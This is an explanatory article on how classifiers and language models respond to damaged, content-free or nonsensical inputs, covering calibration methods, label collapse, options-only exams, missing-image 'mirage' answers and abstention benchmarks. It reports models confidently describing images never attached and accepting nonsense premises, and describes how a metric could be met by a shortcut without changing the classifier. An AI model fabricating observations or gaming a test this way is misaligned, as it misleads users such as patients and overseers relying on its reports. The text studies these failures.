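Entropy training doesn't by itself reject inputs, so Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to reject invalid ones. The first treats an input as invalid if the original classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The second applies a threshold after entropy training. The third adds "invalid" as an extra label and trains the classifier to use it. Each cell gives the accuracy on intact text, then the percentage of damaged inputs detected.

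| Dataset | Original accuracy | Threshold only | Entropy training and threshold | "Invalid" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 83.40 / 57.95 | 86.11 / 89.22 | 85.44 / 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 88.01 / 54.68 | 89.65 / 93.54 | 90.88 / 98.41 |
| QQP | 90.70 | 90.25 / 29.20 | 90.29 / 88.72 | 90.08 / 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 89.46 / 36.82 | 88.24 / 99.43 | 88.73 / 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 90.37 / 35.79 | 92.66 / 95.41 | 92.78 / 96.35 |

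The threshold did poorly because confidence was only slightly lower on damaged text than on valid text. The researchers chose the threshold that detected the most damaged inputs while keeping accuracy on held-out examples within three points of the original. On SST-2, this threshold reduced the classifier's validation accuracy by almost four points and still missed nearly two thirds of the damaged inputs.

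They also applied temperature scaling before setting the threshold, which can't have helped much on the two-label datasets. With two labels, scaling keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so any threshold on the scaled probabilities selects the same texts as some threshold on the original ones.

The extra label detected the most damage on every dataset. Its value depends on how common damaged text is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are damaged and the classifier performs as it did on MNLI, where accuracy on intact texts fell by 1.87 points. It would catch 97 of the damaged texts but lose about 185 correct labels on the intact ones. The number of damaged texts caught would equal the number of correct labels lost if about 2% of the texts were damaged. Some of the lost labels would be false rejections, which a person could correct. On SNLI, the extra label did not reduce accuracy.

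### Transfer to other kinds of damage

The researchers measured all these detection rates on the same nine transformations they used in training. In a separate experiment, they trained the "invalid" label on one transformation at a time and tested it on all nine. The table shows the percentage of damaged inputs detected for some combinations.

| Trained on | Sort | Shuffle | Replace | Drop | PBSMT |
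|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 99.66 | 99.43 | 41.45 | 29.33 | 49.25 |
| CopySort | 75.27 | 67.81 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Replace | 50.21 | 49.22 | 99.11 | 19.26 | 65.22 |
| Drop | 90.61 | 94.42 | 82.90 | 94.81 | 42.02 |
| PBSMT | 25.45 | 21.26 | 76.56 | 58.56 | 98.64 |

Across all nine classifiers, the average detection rate was 99% for the transformation used in training and 60% for the other eight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that training transfers between transformations of the same type. This holds for Sort, Reverse and Shuffle, where every rate was above 98%, but not for the gradient-based transformations, where the classifier trained on Replace detected only 19% of Drop inputs.

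Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. A classifier trained on Drop detected 94% of Shuffle inputs, but one trained on Shuffle detected only 33% of Drop inputs. This may be because a sentence with half its tokens missing is broken in several ways at once, so a classifier has to learn a fairly general idea of bad text to recognise it. A classifier can recognise CopySort inputs much more simply, because both texts contain exactly the same words. Learning to look for this wouldn't help a classifier detect PBSMT's gibberish, and the classifier trained on CopySort detected only 0.05% of it.

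These rates count only damaged inputs, so a classifier that also rejected a great many valid texts would look just as good.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues had already studied transfer in 2018, with a method they called outlier exposure. They trained a classifier towards uniform probabilities on a large collection of unrelated material, then tested it on other collections it had not seen. For unbalanced classes, they suggested using each class's share of the data as the target instead.

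Their extra loss on an outlier x′ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Like the entropy term, the cross-entropy term is best when the output is uniform, but it penalises extreme confidence much more. For three labels, entropy can be at most 1.10 below its ideal value. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and for an output of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 it is 5.04 above its ideal value.

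For text, the researchers used small recurrent networks and sentences from Wikipedia as the outliers. They tested the networks on ten other collections, including restaurant reviews and emails. They set each threshold to catch 90% of the foreign texts and measured the share of valid texts it wrongly flagged. That share fell from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews, from 43.5% to 0.8% for a set of questions, and from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts.

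The outliers had to be varied and realistic. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to valid images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. The nine transformations are artificial in a similar way, which may be why they transfer unevenly. Even the Wikipedia sentences worked considerably better when edited to resemble the valid texts, since the network could otherwise rely on superficial differences.

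Hendrycks and colleagues also found that an extra reject class was less effective than uniform outputs, contrary to the results on the nine transformations. Later evidence from images favors the extra class. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the false positive rate on unfamiliar flower photographs was 0.1% with an extra class and 84.7% with outlier exposure.

The newest text results suggest that the training data matters more than this choice. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) generated outliers with the language model Llama 3 70B and used them to train another, Llama-2 13B, to label online comments as toxic or not toxic, with a third label for foreign texts. The table gives the percentage of foreign texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of valid ones.

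| Foreign texts | Confidence threshold | Extra label, synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 100 | 0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.31 | 10.16 |
| Statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) | 92.77 | 12.66 |

The ordinary classifier was more often confident about the mathematics problems than about the comments. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a mathematics problem is not toxic, but it shows why confidence alone can't identify text that doesn't belong.

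When Abbas and colleagues replaced the third label with a separate detector, the rate for film reviews was similar, at 8.13%, and accuracy on valid comments stayed at 92.04% instead of falling to 89.95%. They attribute the improvement mainly to the synthetic data.

The method did much worse when the foreign texts closely resembled the valid ones. In two tests with different categories of harmful chatbot answers, it accepted 55.78% and 66.38% of the foreign texts. In the first test, accuracy on valid text also fell from 83.54% to 68.91%.

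Most of these tests are not fully independent of the training, because the synthetic outliers used in training imitated the type of foreign text in the test. In one exception, a classifier trained on imitations of ToxiGen and GSM8K rejected all the programming problems in another dataset, MBPP, which the training outliers did not imitate. The outliers in this study were meaningful texts on other subjects, so the results don't establish how well the method would detect word salad.

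### When a test becomes part of the training

Agreement was informative at first because nobody had trained the classifiers to score well on it. High agreement on sorted text suggested that word order contributed little to RoBERTa's labels for ordinary sentences. Once a classifier has been trained on sorted text, low agreement is no longer evidence that word order matters to its labels for ordinary sentences.

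A developer could even meet the targets without training, by adding a short program that returns equal probabilities whenever the words of a text are in alphabetical order. Agreement on Sort would fall to chance and confidence to 1/N, but the classifier itself would be unchanged. It would still label shuffled text with high confidence, and it would not use word order any more than before.

A trained classifier can do something similar internally. It may learn to detect disordered text first, then label the remaining inputs based only on which words they contain. Such a classifier would reject a shuffled version of "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" but still confuse the intact sentence with the one in which the cat does the chasing. Measuring agreement on shuffled text would miss this error, which swapping the two animals would reveal.

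Researchers can keep the measures useful by leaving whole types of damage out of the training data, as in the transfer experiment, or by searching for new failures after training, as Feng and colleagues did. They also need to count how many untidy but valid texts the classifier now rejects. MNLI's telephone transcripts would be a good first test set for this.

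## What do content-free inputs show about language models used as classifiers?

A fine-tuned classifier has an output layer that produces a score for each label. A general-purpose language model has no such layer, but it can be used as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt. Researchers can then leave out the text to be classified and see which label the model rates most likely. This tests confidence more directly than scrambling the words of a review.

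### Reading a label off a language model

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to classify film reviews. One prompt gave the review "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative" and "Beautiful film" with "Positive". It ended with a new review and the word "Sentiment:", so the next word should be the label.

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To use it as a classifier, researchers take the probabilities of the label words and divide each by their sum. If "Positive" has a probability of 0.35 and "Negative" has 0.15, the rescaled values are 0.70 and 0.30. Probabilities of 0.007 and 0.003 would give the same result, even though the next word would then almost certainly be neither label. Rescaling therefore discards a possible sign that neither label fits.

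Zhao and colleagues then put "N/A" where the new review would go. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a rescaled probability of 61.8%, compared with 50% under a uniform distribution. In the terms used for fine-tuned classifiers, its confidence was 0.618. Agreement can't be measured here, because "N/A" is not a damaged version of an original text whose label could be compared.

The preference comes partly from the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, as well as labels whose names are common in its training data. When three of four examples were positive but the last was negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative. Reordering one set of four examples changed accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

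### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues use the response to "N/A" to correct the predictions on real texts. They call the method contextual calibration:

1. Put a content-free input into the prompt and record the rescaled probability of each label, c₁ to c_N.
2. Put the real text into the same prompt and record p₁ to p_N.
3. Divide each p by the c for the same label.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

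$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j / c_j}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review probabilities of 0.70 for "Positive" and 0.30 for "Negative". Dividing these by the probabilities it gives a content-free input, 0.618 and 0.382, yields 1.133 and 0.785, which rescale to 0.59 and 0.41. The label is still positive, but a review that started at 0.60 for "Positive" would end at 0.48 and be labeled negative. The division raises the threshold for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.618.

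The name refers to zeroing a measuring instrument, such as a scale, before use. Ordinary calibration aims to match confidence to accuracy, but this method does not. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted label.

Contextual calibration assumes that a classifier should respond to an uninformative input with a uniform distribution. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label received on "N/A", then rescales the ratios to sum to 1. When the input is "N/A" itself, every ratio is 1, so each of the N labels gets 1/N. The corrected classifier therefore always passes the confidence test on "N/A", and testing it requires a different meaningless input. To target class shares instead of a uniform distribution, one could multiply each ratio by its label's share before rescaling.

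The correction often made classification of real texts much more accurate. With no examples in the prompt, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news stories into four topics. On SST-2, the film review dataset, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0% with eight examples in the prompt. The largest model already scored 95.6% on the same task, and the correction lowered that to 95.3%.

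The choice of filler affected accuracy more than it should have if all fillers were equally free of content. In one SST-2 test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues got 79.0% by averaging the responses to "N/A", an empty string and the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word.

A model can also be trained to give uniform outputs on meaningless inputs. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, had GPT-4 write such inputs, including "A message without purpose", and trained RoBERTa on them. They adjusted only the constants added in the network's layers, about 0.1% of its parameters. On a set of tweets, this raised accuracy without examples from 19.7% to 51.7%, while correcting only the outputs gave 43.4%.

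Accuracy usually peaked after the first few batches of 32 meaningless inputs and then fell. He and colleagues warn that too much of this training can make the model assign uniform probabilities to every input, including real ones, much as a very high temperature would.

### Random words from the task's own texts

"N/A" contains none of the vocabulary of the texts the model has to classify. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found that this vocabulary can bias the prediction by itself. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words instead of a tweet and asked it to label them "hate" or "neutral". The model had no preference when the words were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they were drawn at random from a dataset of tweets, about half of which were hateful.

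The 0.95 may not be a mistake. A jumble of hostile words is some evidence of a hateful tweet, and GPT-J had no information showing that the neutral tweets in this dataset contain much the same words. But someone who knows how the dataset is balanced should discount that evidence, since almost every tweet in it contains such words.

Domain-context calibration does this by using the task's own words as the filler. It pools the words of the unlabelled texts, draws M random texts of average length from the pool, and averages the model's responses:

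$$\bar{c}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P\big(\text{label } i \mid \text{random text } j\big)$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest ratio of p_i to c̄_i. Fei and colleagues used 20 random texts. The table shows the average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 accounts for missed examples and false alarms for each label, then weights all the labels equally.

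| Model | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples, correcting with a standard filler made results much worse, while correcting with the task's own words improved them in every row. Part of the problem is the filler "N/A". On three sentiment datasets, dividing by GPT-J's response to "N/A" shifted its predictions towards "positive". GPT-J must therefore have rated "N/A" as more negative than a typical review, which is understandable for an abbreviation people use when something is missing.

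The tilt towards "hate" also depends on the names of the labels. When Fei and colleagues renamed the two labels X and Y, the tweets' vocabulary no longer favoured either label. But GPT-J did best with the original names once domain-context calibration had removed the tilt, because meaningful names also give the model useful information about the task.

### "N/A" paired with "N/A"

When a task involves two texts, researchers have to replace both with meaningless input. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, object that a prompt with "N/A" as both the question and the answer isn't free of content, because the two texts are identical. The language model they tested favoured "entailment" for such a pair, much as RoBERTa did when one text was a sorted copy of the other. Contextual calibration treats this preference as a bias and makes the model less likely to predict entailment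 for any real pair. Random words don't solve the problem, since two random strings can also seem related by accident.

Their alternative, batch calibration, uses no filler at all. It takes a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs and averages the log probability of each label:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_i(x_m)$$

The prediction for a text x is the label with the highest log p_i(x) − b_i. About ten inputs were enough for good results. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the small (S) and large (L) versions of Google's PaLM 2, with one example per label in the prompt.

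| Task | Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | S | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| MNLI | S | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| QNLI | S | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| Average of 13 tasks | S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| QNLI | L | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 87.9 |
| Average of 13 tasks | L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

The small model's results fit the objection well. Contextual calibration raised accuracy on SST-2, where each input is a single text, and lowered it by 24 points on QNLI, which pairs a question with a passage. But on the large model it raised QNLI accuracy by 5 points, so calibrating with paired fillers doesn't always reduce accuracy. Batch calibration had the best average on both models.

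Batch calibration makes its own assumption, that the labels in the batch are roughly balanced. If 95% of a batch of emails are wanted, the average correctly leans towards "wanted", and subtracting it could cause many wanted emails to be classified as spam. The method's two largest losses on the large model, about 3 points each, were on QQP and MRPC, where one label is much more common than the other.

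### Labels of different lengths

These early tests mostly used single-token label names or read only the first token. Many real tasks have longer names, such as "card delivery estimate" for a bank's customer enquiries. A long name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually very small. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show that dividing by the model's response to a content-free input then works very poorly.

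In their demonstration, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B choose a sentiment label for "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" The labels ranged from "very negative" to "very positive", plus an absurd one, a long passage from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The columns show the probability of each label under four methods.

| Label | Raw | Normalised for length | Contextual | Normalised and contextual |
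|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very positive" | 0.13 | 0.20 | almost 0 | 0.81 |
| "positive" | 0.86 | 0.39 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
| Dickens | almost 0 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The raw probability of the Dickens passage was about 10⁻¹⁴, but its probability after a content-free input was even smaller, so dividing the first by the second gave it the highest score. Normalising for length means taking the n-th root of the probability of a name with n tokens. Used alone, this also favoured Dickens, because each word of a famous passage is easy to predict from the words before it. The combined method takes the root first and then divides by the content-free probability, normalised in the same way.

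Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the methods on eight datasets with 4 to 150 labels, using five examples in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average macro-F1 was 54.2 with raw probabilities, 54.7 with normalisation alone, 15.4 with contextual calibration alone and 63.5 with both. The gain from 54.7 to 63.5 is good evidence that the content-free response contained useful information about the model's preferences. Using both also beat raw probabilities by 8 points on Llama 3.1 70B, and by 11 to 13 points on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-J.

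The combined method did not help on every dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 4 to 6 points below the raw probabilities on the two datasets with the fewest labels, news topics and five-level sentiment. The prompts for these datasets already included examples of nearly every label, so there was probably less to correct. Batch calibration with the same normalisation scored slightly higher than the combined method overall, at 65.9.

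### Yes, no and the letters A to D

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured label preferences in 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. Each answer was correct equally often in their datasets, so a model without a preference should give each one about equally often. Most models answered "no" too often on yes/no questions, and most labeled inference pairs "neutral" too often. Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction", which limited its accuracy on the balanced inference sets to two thirds.

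Their own correction resembles batch calibration, but it calculates the averages from about 100 labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer. An unbalanced batch therefore can't distort it, but it needs labels. They compared three corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
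|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes/no questions on short stories) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Contrary to the objection about paired fillers, contextual calibration did best on SNLI, a task with two texts. Its failure on MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, has a different cause. The model's answers to the real social science questions were already spread almost evenly over the four letters, but its response to a content-free question was evidently uneven. The correction therefore introduced a strong preference where there had been hardly any.

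Contextual calibration changed the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B much less, by between −1.7 and +4.4 points, partly because its predictions were less biased toward particular labels before calibration.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried reusing a correction. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and balance. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats did. A preference measured with one prompt therefore poorly predicts the same model's behaviour with another.

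### Label collapse

In the most extreme cases, the text makes no difference to the label. Guo and Yuan (2026) call this label collapse in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*. They tested three diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, and two ordinary models that write one token after another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The models classified film reviews by sentiment and statements by safety, with 20 pairs of label words. For example, a prompt might label favourable reviews "rich" and unfavourable ones "poor".

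All five models collapsed on some pairs. With "circle" and "square", more than 80% of the answers were "circle" in 170 of 172 test conditions, while "strong" and "weak" worked for every model. A collapsed model scores about 50% on a balanced task, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses. The collapsed model's agreement would be close to 100% under any transformation, since no change to the text affects its answer.

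Collapsed models were also usually confident. Guo and Yuan measured the log-odds of the two label words, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In about 85% of the collapsed conditions, the average log-odds was above 3 or below −3, which corresponds to a probability of at least 0.95 for the favored label.

They then tried to repair the 45 conditions that had collapsed, out of 86 with eight examples in the prompt. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each repaired 16. Batch calibration restored the balance between the two labels in all 45, but this is weak evidence by itself, because subtracting the average log-odds will split almost any set of scores roughly in half. Accuracy also recovered in 36 of them, which is more important. In those conditions, the log-odds still varied with the text, but a large constant preference for one label had hidden the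 variation.

The content-free inputs failed mainly because they understated the model's preference for one label. Suppose the log-odds average 6 on real texts and are 3 on "N/A". Subtracting 3 leaves an average of 3, and the model still gives the same label nearly every time. In the most severely collapsed conditions, contextual calibration failed in all 18 cases where the content-free log-odds were less than 55% of the average on real texts, and worked in four of the five cases where they were at least 80%. For the diffusion models, the researchers also applied the correction while the model was generating its answer. This worked in a few conditions, but with the labels "circle" and "square", at least 99% of the answers were still "circle".

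The gap between the methods was wider with four labels. In a test on news topics with seven models, contextual calibration repaired 49 of 894 collapsed conditions and batch calibration repaired 824. Some of those repairs had little practical value. With 12 or more examples in the prompt, two diffusion models, both called Dream, never generated any of the four label words, although their label-word probabilities looked normal after rescaling.

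## Do current models notice when the question is missing or makes no sense?

Multiple-choice exams allow a modern version of the agreement test. Researchers delete the question, keep the options and check whether a language model still picks the same one. No option is correct without the question, so a model that keeps choosing the same option must be basing its choice on something else.

### Options without a question

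In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The test used 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

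Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 did best on ARC, at 55.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

The study compares accuracies and doesn't give the share of choices that stayed the same with and without the question. But the two accuracies limit that share. Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right in full and a smaller share b right from the options alone. At least a + b − 1 of its choices must be right both times, and at least a − b must have changed from right to wrong, so

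$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - (a - b)$$

If a model scored 95% on the full questions and 55.7% on the options alone, its two sets of answers would agree on between 50.7% and 60.7% of the questions. On an easy exam, accuracy from the options alone is therefore a fair substitute for agreement, and both are about twice the chance level here.

The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option for six of the models. The table shows percentage accuracy, with reasoning, when the models were given only the options.

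| Model | ARC | ARC, "I don't know" added | MMLU | MMLU, "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5 | 50.8 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 52.9 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.4 | 45.3 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| Command R | 44.4 | 45.0 | 40.4 | 38.4 |

Across all 24 comparisons, including the runs without reasoning, accuracy fell in 17 and rose in 7, with an average drop of 1.3 points. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the models were confident enough in an option to avoid "I don't know", but the accuracies can't show that. GPT-5 Mini got 44.3% right on MMLU with "I don't know" as an extra option. It could have chosen that option for all of the other 55.7%, which would be excellent behaviour, or for none of them, which would be poor.

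The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. The researchers told the models to use "any strategy necessary", partly to discourage them from abstaining. With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, and a preliminary check suggested that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer.

### Clues in the options

Answer options can reveal a good deal about a missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium from one ARC item, a model reasoned that the question probably asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees. Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC and found many guesses of this kind. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model went on to pick the right option, and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. The models may have seen some of these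 questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated the original wording.

Other strategies were cruder. The options for a question about exothermic reactions were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

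So 50% accuracy doesn't by itself show a fault in the model, because the answer options are partly informative, like the words of a shuffled film review. It also doesn't show that the model failed to notice the missing question, because researchers told it in the prompt that the question was missing. To test whether a model notices missing information, researchers have to remove something without telling it.

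### Images that nobody attached

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about an image without attaching one. The questions covered 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The rate for most models was between 90% and 100% when the prompt included extra instructions that are common in benchmarks.

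The same models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the images were missing. This figure is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it, and it is not corrected for guessing. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions with the image and 60% without, the ratio is 75%. Guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 64%.

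Much of that accuracy comes from the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A correct answer without the image can therefore be a sensible inference from the text. Describing a missing image is a failure even if the answer is correct, because a patient whose photograph failed to upload may be told that it shows a melanoma.

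GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Results from tests that tell the model something is missing, such as the options-only test, may therefore not apply when the model isn't told.

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image as a diagnostic, which is a test of agreement. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on this comparison. It calls a response "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer both times and the two texts use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7). It calls a response "non-mirage-like" if the model says it can't answer without the image. Everything else is ambiguous, because a changed answer might mean that the model used the image or that it invented something different.

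The "mirage-like" label doesn't prove that a model ignored the X-ray, because a model that relied on the X-ray would still get the label if the text alone suggested the same diagnosis. Ben-Levi and colleagues still found that simple classifiers could predict the label from the model's internal activations when the image was present. They suspect two causes: answering from the text alone and forming a false internal representation of an image. They haven't yet tested this by intervening in the model.

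### Why training barely penalises ignoring an input

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that uses both has an expected log loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing everything. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference is

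$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

This is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the text of a yes/no question makes "yes" 95% likely and the image determines the answer. Ignoring the image then raises average log loss by 0.20. If the text made "yes" and "no" equally likely, the increase would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less a model gains from using the image.

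The penalty is small in such cases but not zero, so a model with enough training should still learn to use the image. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add that the language part of these models starts out heavily trained, which gives the text an early advantage over the image. The argument's strength also depends on the data. Across the ten domains they studied, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

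A second gap doesn't depend on predictability. The training data contain no questions with a blank or unrelated image, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model answers them. RoBERTa's fine-tuning had the same gap, because it included no examples for which every label was wrong. Ahmed and colleagues assume that a model given a blank or unrelated image answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. This assumption fits the confident descriptions in *Mirage*.

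Their remedy is to add the missing cases to training. In the main training stage, each question appears with its own image, a blank image, another image from the same domain and an image from a different domain, and the model learns to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved another image from the same domain, such as a different patient's X-ray.

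As a side effect, models also declined some valid images. When one model was trained four times from different random seeds, the share of valid images it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%, so a developer who trained it only once would have little idea what rate to expect.

### Free answers and nonsense questions

A model that writes free answers has no fixed list of N labels, so its confidence on a meaningless question can't be expected to fall to 1/N. The model should instead abstain by writing that the question has no answer, just as a classifier with an "invalid" label should use that label to reject a meaningless input.

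*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, because the answer is unknown, necessary details are missing, or the question rests on a false premise. A language model judged whether each response declined. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

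BullshitBench focuses on questions that make no sense. Its creator is Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as citing a plausible framework that doesn't exist.

These questions are fluent and grammatical, which makes the test very different from one with scrambled words. A program could spot an alphabetical hypothesis from its form alone, but recognising a bogus framework takes knowledge of the field. Whether these questions are nonsense is also more open to dispute. Gostev's 2026 talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, includes a question about how much of the variation in how often teams release software is due to indentation style and how much to the length of variable names. Claude Sonnet replied, "You can't meaningfully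 measure this." Gemini objected at first, then called both variables good proxies for engineering culture and programming language. Gostev counts this as going along with nonsense, but Gemini's answer isn't absurd, since indentation does vary by programming language and a statistician could run the regression.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena reports that the three graders agree about 80% of the time. In its undated results for 88 configurations, the share of responses graded as clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

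| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

The project's code repository, *BullshitBench v2* by petergpt (Gostev's user name), has a later entry, dated 7 May 2026. The chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the first version's 55 questions, it clearly pushed back on only 8, or 15%, so the result evidently depends a good deal on the choice of questions. Developers have released stronger models since, so this ranking describes the first half of 2026 at best.

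Claude, the top scorer, is also one of the three judges, which could bias the grades, though the other two judges' grades carry equal weight. A bigger weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a program that replied "This question makes no sense" to everything would get full marks. Without a matching set of odd but valid questions, nobody can tell how much of Claude's lead comes from better judgement rather than a greater readiness to object.

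Ashita Orbis's critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, makes the related complaint that the score mixes detecting nonsense with a style of refusing. Its main statistic gives this little support. A model's score correlates at above 0.95 with how often its grades match those of any top scorer, but this is almost bound to happen because a top scorer's grade is nearly always "clear pushback", so matching it is nearly the same as pushing back.

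More reasoning did not reliably improve the scores, and for several model families it lowered them. Gostev read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces and found that they often contained one line questioning the premise, followed by many paragraphs of attempts to solve the problem anyway. He guesses that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and rarely for leaving one unsolved. The *AbstentionBench* result fits this guess, but neither study tests it directly.

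### When a model registers the problem and answers anyway

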